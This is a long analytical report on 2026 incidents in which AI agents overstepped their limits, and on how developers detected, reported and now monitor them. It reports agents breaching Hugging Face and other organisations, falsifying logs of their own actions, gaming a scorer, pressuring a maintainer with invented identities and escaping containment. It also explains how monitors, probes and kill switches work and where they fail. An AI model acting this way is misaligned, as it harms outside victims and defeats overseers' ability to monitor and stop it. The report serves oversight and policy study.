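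Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no reasoning by the company's employees and almost none of the models' own words. That omission matters for a study of delay because the most important decision in the timeline was the one staff made on 27 June to let the evaluation continue, and the public doesn't know why they made it.

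A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference if it had run from when OpenAI understood what had happened. The company told Hugging Face on the day it made the link and the public a day later, which is faster than any of the 72-hour rules require. If the deadline had run from the discovery on 5 July, 72 hours would have ended on 8 July, three days before the breach. Either deadline would have applied only if a law required a report, and Constantin notes that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model.

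### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how the agents had behaved. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, with some of its safeguards switched off for the test.

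More than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours of its first message. After the attack on Hugging Face accelerated on 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board soon joined in. Hugging Face's data was first exposed about two and a half days after the board's first message, so a team that reviewed its logs once a week could have missed the entire build-up.

The agents' reasoning traces would have been useful evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway. A reviewer might have looked first at the tasks that no model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's analysis, these made up 198 of the 898 tasks in the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on tasks that may be impossible seem to have been the most likely to look for a way round them.

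Working out the agents' aims took much longer than finding out what they had done. The investigators first spent two days at OpenAI at the end of July, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They returned on 5 August and again on 15 August, when they received a much fuller set. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during that last visit. By then, 18 days had passed since the start of the first visit. The longest reporting deadline in the American and European rules is 15 days, so a developer that had to explain its agents' motives in a first report could easily have got them wrong.

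The two reports published on 26 August still differ on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents already had a way to produce the answers and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The difference hardly matters to a victim changing its passwords, but it matters a great deal to a developer deciding what to fix in training, because the second account involves a large collective effort to deceive.

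### How far the evidence can be trusted

The investigators had far more access than outsiders usually get. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. The investigators also talked at length with nine researchers. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Their access also had serious limits. They couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack. They had so much text to read that they handed much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues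 admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their findings.

It is also unclear whether the logs are reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, apparently as small experiments aimed at the automatic scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the transcripts and those logs are separate records, and anyone who relies on retrospective review would want to know whether they are.

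Jackson and Ford object to the whole arrangement, in which three people had six days to make sense of the first major breakout of an advanced model, and the company that built the model chose the investigators and decided what they could see. Cotra, one of the three, has also said publicly that nobody should have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily.

The criticism is strongest on delay. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response to the incident. The investigation therefore did not cover the observation in late May, the alert of 19 July or the discovery of the link. The alert of 27 June and the outage fall within the dates, but the investigation did not cover how staff handled them. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims, so the 55-day recognition lag depends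 on OpenAI's own account. The company had little reason to invent warnings that make it look careless, so the signals it admits to are probably real, but there may have been others.

New evidence was still turning up in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes a public trail that outsiders had found. It included a list of web links that Hugging Face had not known about, though the company said their contents duplicated material it already had.

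The exercise may be harder to repeat. About a month after the reports came out, OpenAI dismissed two researchers who had worked on its investigation, including Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact. OpenAI said the two had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not connect their dismissals with METR or the incident, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak says the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

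### Whether today's monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the agents' initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This monitoring covers the agents' reasoning traces as well as their actions. Before the incident, OpenAI focused such monitoring on the coding agents its own staff use and paid much less attention to research runs like this one.

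The timing is plausible. Agents got back onto the internet about 76 hours before they first extracted Hugging Face's data, so a page more than a day before the breach would have come within roughly 52 hours of their return. The alert that started the response came eleven and a half days after their return. On OpenAI's account, the new system would therefore have paged staff more than nine days earlier, giving them a chance to prevent the breach.

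The agents' reasoning was also easy to interpret. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it discovered the board, which any useful monitor should flag. OpenAI also tested a tool called auto-review, in which another model checks a coding agent's riskier actions. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. This is slightly better evidence than the claim about the new monitoring, because OpenAI already offered auto-review to customers and hadn't designed it around this attack.

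Still, the claim is a judgement OpenAI made in hindsight, when it knew what to look for. OpenAI says that hindsight improved its retrospective searches for this type of behaviour. If OpenAI applied the same lessons to its live monitors, their success on this incident is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, which could be high in a test where every agent is trying to hack something. The outside investigators could not check any of this because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside their scope.

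Paging staff earlier also does not guarantee that they will act earlier. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the people who received it correctly identified the message board but let the evaluation run. OpenAI now expects paged staff to pause an activity unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. On 27 June, that rule might have helped more than a faster monitor.

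## How long other incidents of 2026 took to find and report

OpenAI had several warnings about its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In most of the other misalignment incidents with a known history, the developer has disclosed no early warning. Staff found those incidents in stored logs weeks or months after they happened, often because a different failure had just become known.

### The incidents and their dates

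Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, they could get online. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Opus 4.6, in a test from the same supplier.

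The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) were milder. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up practice tasks and carrying them out on random web pages when it reached a police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted an invented tip, which the Philadelphia police's system marked as spam, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

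Anthropic's agents also sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that the forms were incomplete and that the agents filed them after practice environments failed to load. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), the agents sent one application in May and 19 in August, and the department had processed none of them when reviewers found them.

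According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal had an ordinary assignment to research medical spending and was not on a hacking test either. The article reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes agents that targeted real people and organisations during an AISI hacking test. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

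Much less is known about the timing of two other disclosures, one about the three companies that Google's Gemini model hacked and the other about the cases in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

| Incident | Event (2026) | Found | Who or what found it | Affected party told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three intrusions | Earliest in April | 24 July | Anthropic's search of old test runs | 27 July, though one organisation was still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July |
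| Anthropic: fourth intrusion | January | August | Anthropic staff gathering logs for an outside review | Unknown, but by 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic: false homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic's review of transcripts | 7 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic: 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Unknown | Anthropic's review of transcripts | Early October | 9 October |
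| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | OpenAI's search of old runs | 10 September | 24 September |
| Google: Gemini intrusions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Date unknown, after a wait of nearly two months |
| AISI: hacking test | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | AISI's security monitoring | GitHub, the platform involved: unknown, but before 4 August | 4 August |
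| OpenAI: six further incidents | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |

The next table splits the delay into stages. It shows a range where a company gave only the month or said "by" a certain day.

| Incident | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | Notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three intrusions | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 3 days | 3 days |
| Anthropic: fourth intrusion | 6 to 8 months | Unknown, at most 39 days | Unknown, at most 39 days |
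| Anthropic: false homicide tip | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |
| Anthropic: visa applications | Unknown, at least 2 months for the one in May | Unknown | Up to 8 days |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 14 days |
| AISI: hacking test | Up to 3 days | Up to 7 days | Up to 7 days |

### How one disclosure led to the others

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began to search 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had done something similar. It had identified the three intrusions by the next day, although evidence of the earliest had been in the logs since April.

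Anthropic calls this a proactive review and contrasts it with OpenAI's experience. The description is partly fair, since no victim had complained. But US Representative Casar (2026) notes in a letter to the company that the review started only after OpenAI's disclosure. He adds that nothing in Anthropic's answers to Congress suggests its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions.

Anthropic found the fourth intrusion by accident. In August, while putting together transcripts for METR, it noticed a batch in which the model had internet access and that its July search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them, roughly 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four intrusions and nothing else as serious.

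OpenAI found the Medicare breach in much the same way. After the Hugging Face incident, it reviewed what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The Hugging Face breach therefore led to the discovery of at least five other incidents: Anthropic's four intrusions and the Medicare breach in Australia. Transcript reviews also uncovered the homicide tip and the visa applications, but it is less clear what prompted those reviews.

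The delays before discovery therefore mostly reflect how long before the search an incident happened, and are a poor measure of how hard it was to spot. For example, Casar's letter dates the research model's intrusion to June. Anthropic found it on the same day and with the same search as the April intrusion, so the April case took longer to find only because it was older. Both might still be undiscovered if OpenAI's agents had never reached Hugging Face.

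AISI's incident is the exception. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system through an anonymity network. The team running the test began examining the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Mythos 5 carried out most of this activity and one of the intrusions that Anthropic overlooked, so the choice of model can't explain why AISI was so much faster.

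AISI caught the agent partly by luck, because the agent sent data by an unusual route. AISI had general monitoring of its network but nothing designed to watch the test itself. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. AISI acknowledges that purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is now introducing it.

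Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic took a blunter measure in October by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Access will stay off until the company can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. The precaution is sensible, but it also suggests that Anthropic could not yet rely on its monitoring to catch such incidents.

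The affected organisations did not reliably detect the incidents. Neither of the two that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion. In some cases automatic defences worked without anyone learning what had happened. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Philadelphia's spam filter kept the false tip from reaching detectives. Neither response led Anthropic to discover that its own model was responsible.

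### How long companies waited to tell the people affected

Once a company has found an incident, it controls how quickly it reports it, and these delays varied widely. Anthropic found its three intrusions on a Friday and sent notices the following Monday, but Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the tip. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal.

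If a rule had required each company to notify the affected party within 72 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have heard at least 26 days sooner, nearly a third of the 83 days between the breach and OpenAI's email. The Philadelphia police would have heard six days sooner than they did, after 81 days. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into would not have benefited. The value of a short deadline therefore depends heavily on how the company already handles notification. In this small sample, it would have helped most where the company had decided to finish its investigation before notifying the affected party.

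OpenAI has since apologised for that decision. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company eventually sent a five-paragraph email.

Some of the email depended on investigation. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, which it could not responsibly have said on the first day. But OpenAI also identified a weakness in a public government server and named an affected page. With that information alone, Services Australia could have started the repair in August.

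OpenAI sent the email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and described the problem as a "security vulnerability". Staff read it about 36 hours later during a daily check. They spent the following Monday and Tuesday confirming that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

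Recognition lag occurred again, this time at the agency that received the warning. Its staff treated the email as another possible flaw to validate, although an AI agent had already used the flaw to break in. A developer could meet a 72-hour deadline with an email like this one without the recipient realizing that an AI agent had already broken in. A rule about notifying victims would need to specify who must receive the notice and require it to state plainly that an AI model has already acted.

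Publication usually followed soon after notice, though Google waited nearly two months. Anthropic published two or three days after telling the police and the organisations its models had broken into. In Australia, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach and questioned OpenAI's delay, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*. Government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready.

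### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test setup. It judged the intrusions to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). In Anthropic's view, the models attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the exercise. They had some reason to think so, since Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. The main evidence for this view was the models' reasoning traces, which repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated.

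By 9 September, Anthropic had changed its assessment and found two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

The change came largely from experiments on Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package. Researchers restarted it from points in the middle of the incident and altered the evidence it saw. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, stronger signs that its surroundings were real should have stopped it, but they mostly didn't. It became more willing to acknowledge that it might do real harm, yet it continued until the evidence was unambiguous.

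The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it had no ongoing attack to justify. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Analysis of the model's internal activity weakly supported the same conclusion.

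Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised this. The research model had stopped by itself when it realised its target was real, and in July Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. But when researchers re-ran the episode, the model kept attacking in most runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

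Newer models seem to be an improvement, though for a different reason than Anthropic gave in July. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models always stated first, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

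The misconfigured tests are still part of the explanation. Anthropic believes that none of the four intrusions would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* goes further and describes "a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures". The open connection explains how the models could reach real companies, and their biased reasoning helps explain why they attacked them. These faults need separate repairs, because closing the connection would not correct a model's tendency to explain away evidence.

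### What a report due within days would have contained

The revised explanation came 47 days after Anthropic found the first three intrusions. A 72-hour deadline from discovery would have expired on 27 July, and a 15-day deadline on 8 August. A report filed by either date would probably have named the right models, victims and actions. It would also have given a cause that Anthropic later abandoned, and it would have counted one intrusion too few unless staff had found the fourth by then.

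Anthropic attributes both errors partly to its wish to disclose quickly. It says this limited the first analysis and, along with the volume of material, led it to use the search method that missed some transcripts. This supports the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that hurried reports are unreliable, and is better evidence than anything in the Forum's own brief.

Still, Anthropic could have reported quickly without offering a conclusion about what its models believed. Within 11 days, 22 members of Congress pointed out in a letter that the company seemed to be relying on the models' written reasoning alone (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They noted that Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. Anthropic now agrees that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

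AISI published seven days after finding its incident, compared with six for Anthropic, and avoided the mistake. Both organisations had to explain the behaviour of Mythos 5. AISI described what the agents did, listed the features of the test that may have contributed, and said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines that behaviour in more depth, came out 87 days after the discovery.

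A deadline of a few days therefore seems workable for reporting what a model did, provided that the company may list the cause as "unknown". It becomes a problem if the rules or the company's lawyers require a cause immediately to decide whether the event counts. Going by Anthropic's July account, an authority would have classed these intrusions as configuration errors, and could have left them there permanently if nobody had been required to revisit them. The European code's four-weekly updates would suit such a case better than a single report, although even the first update would have come before Anthropic revised its explanation.

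### The incidents nobody has found

These tables include only incidents that someone eventually found. An agent's failure from last spring that no one has found yet is not in them, so the longest delays are missing and the typical delay is probably longer than it looks. For example, at the end of July, the longest known delay in finding one of Anthropic's intrusions was under four months. A few weeks later, a single additional case raised it to at least six months.

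The incidents people find also depend on what they search for. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts began with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. That is a good way to find a model breaking into someone else's systems, but it would be a poor way to find an agent that did deliberately bad work on its developer's own code without going online. The search had limits even for online behaviour. Anthropic discovered the homicide tip 19 days after publishing the results, so either the scan had not covered that test or the tip had not stood out as serious.

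A model's excuses can also mislead a search that relies on an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested a newer monitor that reads reasoning traces after the event, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion. The model's repeated claims that everything was simulated led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. The larger search did pick out the intrusion, but Anthropic already knew about it by then, so it is unclear how many unknown cases with equally plausible excuses that search would catch.

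Nearly all the incidents with known details left traces in the outside world, such as a submitted form or a break-in. Almost none involved a model quietly misleading its own developer, drifting from its goal or sabotaging its work. Such cases may be rare, but they may also go unrecognised in logs.

A company's number of reported incidents is also weak evidence of how well its models behave. Anthropic appears so often partly because it searched widely and published what it found. Other developers may have had fewer incidents or searched less thoroughly.

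The members of Congress asked Anthropic how often in the past year one of its internally deployed models had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events it had disclosed. According to Casar's letter of 2 September, the company's reply did not address the question. Casar also asked whether Anthropic could now say that the three intrusions were the only ones. Anthropic had already found the fourth in August, and disclosed it a week after his letter.

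## How monitoring works and how fast it raises an alarm

Monitoring is meant to catch failures while the agent is still working or soon afterwards, rather than months later in old logs. OpenAI has published enough figures about its own system to show how quickly monitoring can now raise an alarm, but it is much harder to tell how many failures never trigger one.

### How a session becomes an alert

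A session is one continuous piece of work by an agent, from the first instruction to the last action, and can take anywhere from a minute to several days. Software logs the session as it runs, and the log has to include more than the agent's final answer. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor in the system OpenAI described in March received the user's and developer's messages, the agent's reasoning trace, every command the agent gave to another program, and the results of those commands.

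The monitor then reads the log. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, to look for behaviour that conflicted with what the user wanted or with the company's rules. The monitor gives each suspicious session a category and a severity level, which determine whether a person reviews it. OpenAI shows its staff only the sessions that appear problematic, partly to limit how much of their colleagues' work they read. A serious failure that gets a low severity level therefore stays unread among millions of harmless sessions until someone does a retrospective review.

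Severity is also a matter of judgement. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives examples of actions that a newer monitor missed in tests, all of which the company rated as low severity. In one, the agent tried to get into other employees' machines for no good reason, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. Neither did much damage, but the second looks like a near miss and would probably have scored higher if the rating were based on what could have happened.

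After scoring, an analyst opens the flagged session and decides whether the alert is real. If it is, the analyst escalates it to people who can stop the work. In March, OpenAI's alerts went to a safety oversight team and a security response team. OpenAI now pages safety, security and research staff together for the most urgent alerts. This makes sense because security responders treated signs of misalignment as an ordinary break-in over the summer.

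### Alarms that don't depend on reading the log

Companies had network and identity alerts long before they had AI agents, and neither kind requires any understanding of what an agent is trying to do. A network alert fires when a machine contacts an unusual address or sends data in an unusual pattern. An identity alert fires when an account uses its permissions in a way it normally doesn't.

These older tools raised most of this year's known live alarms: network alerts at OpenAI on 27 June and at AISI on 28 July, and an identity alert at OpenAI on 19 July. OpenAI has since begun to apply one baseline of network and identity monitoring across its research systems. It is also adding sensors on individual machines, and tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task should touch and so should produce few false alarms. These tools are of little use against quiet failures, such as an agent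 reporting tests it never ran, because those failures involve no strange traffic and touch no decoys.

Activation probes instead monitor the model's internal computation. A probe is a small classifier that looks for patterns in the long series of numbers a model computes for every piece of text it writes. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, from 2024, describes an early version, tested on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave under certain conditions. The researchers trained the probes on small, generic datasets that contained nothing specific to those models, and the probes separated safe prompts from ones that would trigger the bad behaviour.

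Developers now use probes in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes probes that run on every token (a word or fragment of a word) that a monitored model produces. In September the interpretability company Goodfire published probes for reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and that probes can detect it in real time and at scale.

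A probe takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the numbers the probe uses. But it outputs only a score, and an analyst can't tell from that what the agent did or why. OpenAI therefore uses probes as a first filter. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages that follow: a model that reviews the flagged activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Each stage takes more resources than the one before and handles fewer cases.

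### What each kind of check can stop

| Check | When the first signal comes | Main cost | What it can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Before the action takes effect | A delay at each risky step, and interruptions for the user | The action itself |
| During a session | Within minutes, at best | Computing power: about 20% of what the monitored work uses, by OpenAI's estimate | The rest of the session |
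| After a session | Within 30 minutes of the end, in OpenAI's March system | One automated reading of each session | Repeats, and some of the consequences |
| Retrospective review | Weeks or months later | Occasional searches of enormous archives | Repeats, and damage that victims can still repair |

Only a check before the action can prevent the harm entirely. OpenAI's auto-review works this way, and the company now requires it by default for employees who use its coding agent, Codex, according to a Japanese-language report from 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Such checks tend to judge one action at a time, but OpenAI found that on a long task, each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

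OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the session as it develops. It can pause the agent and alert the user, who reviews the work and lets it continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt users less often. This tuning is a trade-off, because users who are interrupted too often will want to switch the monitor off.

A review that starts after the session ends is too late to prevent irreversible actions. One of OpenAI's long-running agents submitted a research result to a public competition on GitHub, a site for sharing code, although the company had told it to post only to an internal channel. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other people had already seen it, and several later record-breaking entries in the competition cited it. The harm was slight, but a leaked password or a patient's records would have been just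 as hard to take back.

Long sessions also delay detection if the monitor starts reading only after the session ends. If an agent goes wrong in the second hour of a three-day task, the first signal comes about 70 hours later. A developer could truthfully say that it reviews every session within 30 minutes of its end and still take nearly three days to detect a failure.

Retrospective review is the slowest method, but unlike the others, it lets reviewers use what has been learned since the events they are examining, as Anthropic's reviewers did after OpenAI's disclosure in July. A developer that relies only on live monitoring has one chance to recognise each failure.

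### OpenAI's March figures and the gap in them

By March, OpenAI had been running its monitor on internal coding agents for five months. It had covered tens of millions of sessions and missed less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups. About 1,000 conversations triggered an alert of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately provoking the agents to test them. No real conversation reached the top level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming (sustained deception in pursuit of the model's own aims).

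Tarre reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others that might have gone unnoticed. In one flagged case, an agent that had been refused access tried several ways round the restriction before complying. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. Afterwards, similar cases became less frequent but didn't stop.

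Matching the employees' reports is a fairly weak test, however, because people report what they happen to notice, so these were probably among the easier cases. OpenAI also tested the monitor on agents that tried to sabotage code, and it caught all of them. The company says this exercise was easier than real work in several respects.

The coverage figure of more than 99.9% applies to internal coding traffic in standard set-ups. It did not include research runs like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach four months later. OpenAI's accounts of its monitoring before the breach differ slightly. On 18 August it wrote that it had focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs, but in its technical report eight days later it described the focus as internal coding rather than research work. According to both accounts, many runs in which models used tools had no such monitor.

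### How fast the alarm is now

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the breach. By August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, a stronger model that it suspected had critical hacking ability, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. By November, according to 日本時事新聞, the company monitored all internal use of frontier models that involved tools.

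OpenAI's monitoring has involved three different 30-minute time limits, which are easy to confuse. In March, OpenAI reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their end. Since August, it has aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

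Together the two August rules allow about an hour between when the system first detects suspicious activity and a pause. That is much shorter than the weeks OpenAI's staff took to connect the signals of May to July, but an agent can still do something serious in that time. The one that posted to GitHub needed about an hour to find a way out of its restricted environment. Neither target includes the time between the agent's action and its first detection, though probes that run on every token should keep it short. OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it paged did not respond.

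On 20 September, an agent in a training task gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run did not stop for another two and a half hours. If staff had followed the August rule and the stop had worked immediately, the agent would have halted within about 50 minutes of its first action. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that the stopping mechanism failed.

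Detection worked well, but intervention didn't. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. In November it announced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November, and 日本時事新聞 reports its main commitments. A model is to stop producing output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The halt acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop button. If Control Room fails, frontier models in research are to stop as well.

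The 35 seconds is the time OpenAI needs to stop a model after someone decides to, and doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem. The delay matters more when many agents work at once. OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and at that scale 35 seconds amounts to about 97 hours of agent time. The company is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

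OpenAI's systems now stop the work automatically and page the security team if monitoring shows that a model in research has reached the internet. This change may matter more than the halt because it takes the decision to stop away from people, at least for failures that can be defined precisely enough for a machine to detect. On 27 June, people made that decision and let the test continue.

Monitoring can therefore detect failures like the one in September in about 15 minutes. Almost all of the delay before an authority hears of such a failure would come from the company's own deliberation, which a short reporting deadline can reduce.

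The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before OpenAI announced the monitoring in August, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic's decision in October to take its internal evaluations offline makes a fast alarm less important for break-ins, but doesn't help with failures that happen entirely inside the company.

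### Why a low false alarm rate still produces many false alarms

Serious failures are rare, so finding them takes a lot of work even with a good monitor. Suppose a developer runs one million agent sessions a day, and ten of them contain a serious failure. The monitor catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

- Real alerts: 90% of 10, or 9.
- False alerts: 0.1% of the other 999,990 sessions, or about 1,000.
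- Review time at 15 minutes each: about 250 hours a day.

That is 10 or 11 people reading alerts at every hour, and fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. An analyst who has closed a hundred false alarms in a row may well close the next alert too quickly. If that alert is real, the failure goes unrecognised even though detection latency was short.

The pause rule would also fail. Staff would have to clear about 42 alerts an hour, and each alert not cleared within 30 minutes would stop somebody's work. OpenAI can run such a rule only because it applies to a small number of very serious alerts.

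Having a second, more careful monitor check the first one's alerts greatly reduces the number of false alerts people have to review. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones, people would receive about 8 real alerts and 10 false ones a day, which would take four and a half hours to review. The second monitor can be an expensive model because it reads only about 1,000 sessions instead of a million. OpenAI layers its monitors for this reason. Adding the second monitor would mean missing one more failure a day, and it can't catch failures that the first one didn't flag.

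The improvement also depends on the two readers making different mistakes. In a hacking test, nearly every session contains something that looks like an attack, so both readers may raise false alarms on the same sessions. The workload would then fall by much less than calculated.

OpenAI's March figures look far better than those in the example. A thousand moderate alerts in five months is about seven a day, which would take less than two hours to review. Even if the monitor had covered only ten million sessions and every alert had been false, the false alarm rate for these alerts would have been about one in 10,000, a tenth of the rate in the example.

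The low number of alerts could mean that the monitor is very good at dismissing harmless sessions, or that OpenAI set the alert threshold so high that the monitor misses real failures. Distinguishing between the two would require knowing how many failures the monitor misses, which OpenAI said in March it could not yet measure with confidence on real traffic.

### What zero alerts can establish

The March report of no top-level alerts limits how high the true rate of such alerts is likely to be. If each session had the same chance *p* of triggering one, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is almost exactly 3/*n* for large *n*. If the monitor read exactly ten million sessions, the true rate is therefore probably no higher than 3 in ten million.

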